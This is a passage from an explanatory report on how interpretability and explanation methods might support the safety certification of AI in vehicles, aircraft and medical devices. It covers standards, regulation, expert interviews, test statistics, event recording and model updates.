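ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, covers malfunctions. A planner that ignores its camera may have no malfunction in this sense, because every part works as built. ISO 21448 covers such cases, in which a system causes harm because its intended function is inadequate. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels et al., 2024) reports that ISO 21448 recommends analysing the interpretability of machine-learning software to show that decisions rest on relevant data and not on artefacts. A manufacturer can make the result a pass/fail criterion. Such an analysis comes close to testing whether an estimate has sensor support, but the standard only recommends it, and a manufacturer could do it as well by swapping camera images as by reading activations.

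ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case but lets the manufacturer choose most of the methods. ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, is binding in countries that apply it and requires a recorder for events such as takeover requests and emergency manoeuvres.

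In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on what manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices should submit, focusing on data, performance, and information for users. US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, which gives developers a commercial reason to explain individual outputs.

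Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to interpret and override its output, and to stop the system. Article 86 lets a person ask for an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, including the part the AI system played. It covers only listed uses, such as credit scoring and emergency patient triage, so a driver couldn't invoke it after phantom braking.

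None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. Cars and aircraft come under their own legislation, which has to take the Act's requirements into account. The Commission is still working out which systems count as high-risk. Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act* (2026) describes a consultation that ran until 23 June.

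| Text | For users | For developers and certifiers | For investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Timely, understandable explanations | Explanation methods of the applicant's choice | Inputs and outputs in sequence |
| UN Regulation 157 | System status and takeover requests | Safety documentation, audits and driving tests | Times of takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres and similar events |
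| FDA draft guidance | Labelling on use, performance and limits | Data and performance evidence | Reports of deaths and serious injuries, under separate rules |
| EU AI Act | Articles 13 and 14, and Article 86 for people affected by some decisions | Technical documentation | Automatic event logs |

EASA's recording objective is the most useful of these for investigating an unsupported estimate. A log of takeover requests can show that a car issued one at 14:03, but nobody can recompute a risk score from it.

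### Interviews with certification experts

Between January and March 2024, Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists in AI and certification who came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. They reported that explanation methods had helped them find errors in existing models, check during development whether a model was plausible, and understand their data. Projects failed when the intended audience couldn't follow the explanations, when experts had no time to look at them, or when a method gave different results on each run. Many practitioners used SHAP because it is free and easy to run, although they doubted its reliability.

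Some interviewees expected explanation methods to have little influence on certification, because performance thresholds already exist or because no explanation of a complex model could be complete enough. Others, especially those who had used the methods successfully, wanted them included as a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal proofs. Almost all thought that nobody can truly measure how explainable a system is, or that doing so would at least require user studies. Fresz and colleagues conclude that the methods will at most be helpful in certification.

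They also argue that more interviews would hardly have changed this result. That is doubtful, because they recruited participants from their own professional networks in three neighbouring countries. The specific objections are more valuable than the overall verdict. Two interviewees pointed out that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence fits the standard but assume the evidence is correct. An explanation method can produce wrong evidence even when everyone is honest, and a dishonest manufacturer could obtain almost any explanation it wanted.

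Another interviewee noted that ordinary testing relies on the uniformity hypothesis, the assumption that one test case represents a whole class of similar cases. In the invented empty-road case, an engineer might treat "left turns with an empty view" as one class and test a few. If the model relies on a painted arrow, the class contains two groups, and a test at a junction with an arrow doesn't show how the model behaves at junctions without one.

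Later publications have added guidance and arguments but little direct evidence. The interviewees had asked for clear advice on which method to use when, and in September 2025 ISO/IEC published a technical specification on approaches to explainability and interpretability (ISO/IEC, 2025). *Explainable AI* (2026) argues that explanation could be used to inspect models, much as engineers inspect physical structures, by checking whether a model relies on physically meaningful features.

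There appears to be no public example yet of a safety-critical system whose approval depended on inspection of its activations. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first certified applications to be runway-overrun alerts and then traffic detection, within 12 months of his undated article. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA expects no approval before 2035 for systems that make decisions automatically under human oversight.

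### A safety-case fragment

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Ward's *Interpretability techniques*, guidance from the University of York, recommends deciding who needs to understand what before choosing a method. For the invented junction, a certifier needs to know whether the risk estimate responds to the camera, which can be tested only once "responds" is defined numerically.

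For the invented junction, a sound estimator gives scores of 0.44 with an empty view and 0.88 with something in view. These are odds of 0.8 and 7.2, a ninefold difference. If the base rate of dangerous turns were 2% instead of 80%, the scores would be about 0.4% and 3.5%, but the odds would still differ by a factor of nine. A criterion stated in odds therefore remains usable when engineers correct the base rate. The fragment below requires at least a fivefold difference, to allow for imperfect vision.

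| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In daylight, with a clean camera and an unblocked view, replacing an empty junction with a matched one that has traffic raises the odds of collision at least fivefold |
| Evidence from behaviour | 3,000 matched pairs from separate junctions, with no failures; swapping one empty junction for another barely changes the odds |
| Evidence from inside the network | Copying activations from the run with traffic into the empty run raises the estimate; a method that found 16 of 20 planted arrow shortcuts finds none here |
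| Assumptions | The test junctions resemble those the car will meet; the car runs the tested weights; other software detects a dirty or blocked camera |
| Defeating findings | A matched pair below fivefold; a group of junctions, such as those without a painted arrow, where the odds barely change; different weights in the car |

The operating conditions in the claim are part of the operational design domain, the conditions in which the manufacturer permits the system to work. The claim would be false without them, because a sound estimator should respond less to an empty picture when fog makes the picture uninformative.

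The original invented model, which gives 0.80 for both pictures, fails on the first pair. The evidence in the table would have to come from a repaired model, such as one that engineers had retrained on many more examples of safe left turns.

Even a model that passes could report the wrong level of risk. Estimates of 0.01 for the empty junction and 0.05 for the busy one satisfy the claim, but both would be dangerously low if one in ten turns at each junction ended in a collision. The safety case therefore also needs the claim that, among turns given the same estimate, the proportion that end in a collision is close to that estimate.

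A certifier should be able to reproduce the evidence, not just read it. This requires the weights, the image pairs and the analysis code. Reproducing the evidence would answer the objection that certifiers assume it is correct. The inspection tool may need approval too. In its conference paper, EASA says that an AI-based tool should undergo qualification, a check that it is fit for purpose, if people rely on its output in safety work without fully verifying it. A language model that audits a risk estimator, like the one in the stroke study, would be such a tool if the manufacturer submitted the model's report without checking it.

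### What 3,000 successful tests prove

If a model fails in a share p of scenes, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent scenes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 3,000 scenes, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, so the system could still fail in one scene out of every thousand. A single failure in the test would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

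Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Suppose a car makes five left turns an hour. A failure rate of 0.1% per turn then means up to one failure in 200 hours, five million times the aviation figure. Most failures would not cause a crash, and a separate emergency brake might catch nearly all the rest. But even if only one failure in 10,000 led to a catastrophe, the rate could still be 500 times too high. If the emergency brake used the same camera, the two systems could fail together, so multiplying their failure rates would be wrong.

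Testing alone can't close this gap. Three billion hours without a catastrophe would be enough, but a fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven 30 hours a month, would take 83 years to reach that total. Certifiers of conventional aircraft software avoid the problem by prescribing how rigorously engineers must develop and check the code, instead of asking for a measured failure rate. This is harder to do for a learned model because nothing links its weights to its requirements.

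The bound of 0.1% also assumes that the scenes are independent and come from the conditions in which the car will drive. If the 3,000 scenes came from only 30 junctions, and the model either works or fails at a whole junction, the sample size is effectively 30 and the upper bound is 9.5%. If the scenes were consecutive frames recorded at ten a second, all 3,000 would cover only five minutes of driving.

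An average over many scenes can also leave some conditions untested. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that there are no safety gaps anywhere in the permitted conditions, and suggests dividing them into small cells to check how much data each one contains. Ten conditions such as light, rain and traffic density, with five levels each, produce 9.8 million cells, and the 3,000 scenes would reach at most 0.03% of them. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concludes that testing alone is insufficient and turns to formal proofs.

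### Where inspection can contribute

Inspecting the network doesn't lower the 0.1% bound on its failure rate, because that bound depends on how many test scenes the model passes. Inspection is more useful for deciding which scenes to test. Suppose 2% of left turns have no painted arrow. A random sample of 3,000 turns would contain about 60 of them, and even if the model passed all 60, its failure rate on turns without an arrow could still be nearly 5%. If inspection suggests that the model relies on arrows, engineers can test it on 600 turns without one, which would lower the bound for those turns to 0.5% if the model passes them all.

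Inspection can also reveal hazards that nobody had listed. Motzkus and Bernhard's finding about the unused rear camera suggests a lane-change test with a car visible only in that camera's view. They also found that a car-ahead feature altered the traffic-light score, which suggests a test with a parked van and no junction nearby. In both cases, a finding about the network's internals leads to a behavioural test that a certifier can understand and repeat.

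When engineers change a design, inspection can show whether the repair worked for the intended reason. If retraining lowers the invented model's estimate for the empty junction to 0.44, the drop might come from the camera information or only from a lower base rate. Matched image swaps would distinguish the two causes, and patching could show where in the network the camera information now reaches the score. Engineers would still need new driving tests, since a repair can cause faults elsewhere.

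In its concept paper, EASA asks for monitors that check, while the system is in service, whether inputs lie within the permitted conditions, outputs stay within performance limits, and the system's confidence is high enough. The invented model might pass all three checks, because an empty junction is an ordinary input, 0.80 is a permitted output, and the network could be confident. A more direct monitor would run the network again on a reference image and record how much the estimate changes. This would roughly double the computation for each estimate checked, so a car might do it on only a small sample of turns. Another option is to monitor the network's activations.

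The case for internal methods is stronger after an incident, because the investigator has one known event to explain and doesn't need to find every possible fault. Patching the recorded run can show which input led to the braking, and the training data may show why. Ward gives a sample requirement that people can explain individual decisions well enough to identify the cause of an accident. A manufacturer can meet this requirement only if it plans in advance what to record.

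### What to record

To reconstruct an estimate, an investigator needs:

- the camera frames and other sensor data as the network received them, after any cropping or scaling
- every context input
- any memory that the model carried over from earlier frames
- the exact weights, preprocessing code and numerical settings
- the estimate, the threshold and the resulting action, all with times
- warnings from monitors, such as a report of a dirty camera

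Engineers don't need to store the activations, because a replay recomputes them. Raw images take a lot of space. A two-megapixel colour camera at ten frames a second produces about 60 megabytes a second, so 30 seconds from eight cameras takes about 14 gigabytes. Compression reduces this but alters the pixels, so engineers should check in advance that a compressed recording reproduces the original estimate to within the noise floor.

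A car with limited storage could overwrite its recordings and keep only those around hard braking. That would preserve the empty-road incident but miss cases where the risk score is too low. If the score stays at 0.05 while a cyclist rides into the car's path, the car doesn't brake, and no recording is saved unless there is a collision. Keeping some moments at random would catch a few of these cases and supply ordinary turns for comparison, without the selective sampling that can distort training data.

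EASA's concept paper states that accident recordings should start automatically no later than the system itself and include the sequence of inputs and outputs. The memory has to survive long periods without power and, on an aircraft, a crash. Investigators also need tools to read damaged memory and convert the data into a form people can analyse. Recordings for routine safety monitoring don't need crash protection, but they must be good enough to show when behaviour deviated from expectations, by how much, and whether such deviations are becoming more common.

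Recordings also contain data about people. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that nobody should use pilots' operational data for punishment or commercial exploitation. Similar concerns apply to drivers and passers-by in dashboard and street images, so a recording rule has to specify who gets access and for how long.

### After a model changes

Retraining changes the weights, so an activation direction that represented "left turn" in the old model may represent something else in the new one. Findings about the old model's activations therefore can't support a claim about the updated car.

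A model can also become riskier without retraining. Di Francesco and colleagues define model risk as the expected impact over all scenarios and outputs. For a limited number of each, this is

R = Σ_s Σ_o P(s) × P(o | s) × I(s, o)

Here P(s) is how often scenario s occurs, P(o | s) is the chance that the model then gives output o, and I(s, o) is the resulting harm or cost. Retraining the model changes P(o | s). Moving a car to another city changes P(s), and perhaps P(o | s) if the streets look different.

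In one arrangement for a weld-sorting network, a human inspector checks only the X-rays in which the network reports a serious defect. If porosity is the only defect that occurs, this is the cheapest of the three arrangements compared only when more than 82.4% of welds are sound. For cracks, the figure is 87.2%. A batch of poorer welds could therefore make a different arrangement preferable even if the network does not change. The calculation assumes that human inspectors never make mistakes, so the true thresholds would differ.

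EASA's concept paper lists which objectives apply again when someone reuses an approved model.

| Change | Explanation methods | Confidence, monitoring and recording |
|---|---|---|
| New location, such as another airport | Apply again | Apply again |
| New function | Apply again | Apply again |
| New development software | Apply again | Apply again |
| New onboard computer | No change expected | Apply again |

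The exception for a new onboard computer is questionable, because some attribution methods can give different results for a copy of the network optimised for another chip. Rounding can also change the network's scores. Repeating a few recorded runs on the new computer would be an easy check.

When developers train a new model from an existing one, EASA lets them reuse explanations of the original but asks them to add whatever the new training requires. The old explanations can reasonably guide where to look, but a claim that the new model uses its camera still needs new tests. The FDA lets a manufacturer describe planned modifications and how it will validate them in a predetermined change control plan, and then make those changes without a new submission. Such a plan could include the matched image swaps, with the fivefold criterion as a condition for release.

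Frequent updates also limit how much evidence accumulates for each version. The fleet of 100,000 cars drives three million hours a month. If the manufacturer replaces the model every month, a month without a catastrophe supports an upper bound of only one catastrophe per million hours for that version. Evidence from older versions is relevant if little has changed, but someone has to justify that assumption. Comparing the versions' internals could help by showing which parts of the network the update altered.

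If engineers use the same 3,000 test pairs to choose between successive versions, they gradually select models that suit those pairs, and the 0.1% bound no longer holds. An independent body could keep part of the test set hidden and replace it regularly.

### Whether to make inspection mandatory

Developers may have little incentive to inspect their models unless the law requires it. Fresz and colleagues' interviewees said that explanation methods often don't seem valuable enough to fund, especially when a client has commissioned the project. Manufacturers also control the weights and recordings, so outsiders can't inspect a model without their cooperation. Even NHTSA's Tesla investigation ended without a public technical explanation. A legal requirement could at least ensure that someone inspects the model.

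The European Cockpit Association goes further and considers systems unsuitable for safety-critical aviation if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. A literal reading would exclude most camera-based networks, including some that might prevent accidents. One of the 15 interviewees suggested the opposite standard: approve a system if it can be expected to reduce deaths and injuries overall. But reliable casualty figures are available only after many people have used the system.

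*Explainable AI* makes an appealing but incomplete comparison between explanation methods and structural inspection. Engineers who inspect metal parts can measure how often a technique finds cracks of a known size. Few explanation methods have comparable figures for how often they find shortcuts a model has learned, and those figures come mostly from tests with planted faults, which may be unusually easy to find. A rule that required "an explanation" would encourage manufacturers to run the most convenient tool and file its output.

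Such a file could reduce safety by making people more confident than the evidence warrants. Di Francesco and colleagues cite a Bank of England review of the 2008 financial crisis, which found that sophisticated risk models had provided false assurance and led people to ignore simpler warning signs. One interviewee warned that standards committees may lack the time to follow a fast-moving field. A rule could therefore lock in today's methods for years.

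Under the British principle of ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", a company must also keep reducing risk until the cost of reducing it further is disproportionate to the benefit. Full internal inspection may be hard to justify if the network is small enough for a solver to verify, or if a person checks every output. It is easier to justify for a camera-based planner that can brake on a motorway.

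The evidence supports only limited requirements. Regulators could reasonably require manufacturers to test models with matched input swaps, record the data needed to reproduce the model's estimates, and keep a copy of every released model, because these measures rely on well-understood techniques and keep later inspection possible. They could also require manufacturers to give investigators access to the weights after a serious incident. For approval, regulators should leave the choice of internal methods open, but a manufacturer that cites one as safety evidence should have to publish how often the method detects planted faults and how often it flags sound models.
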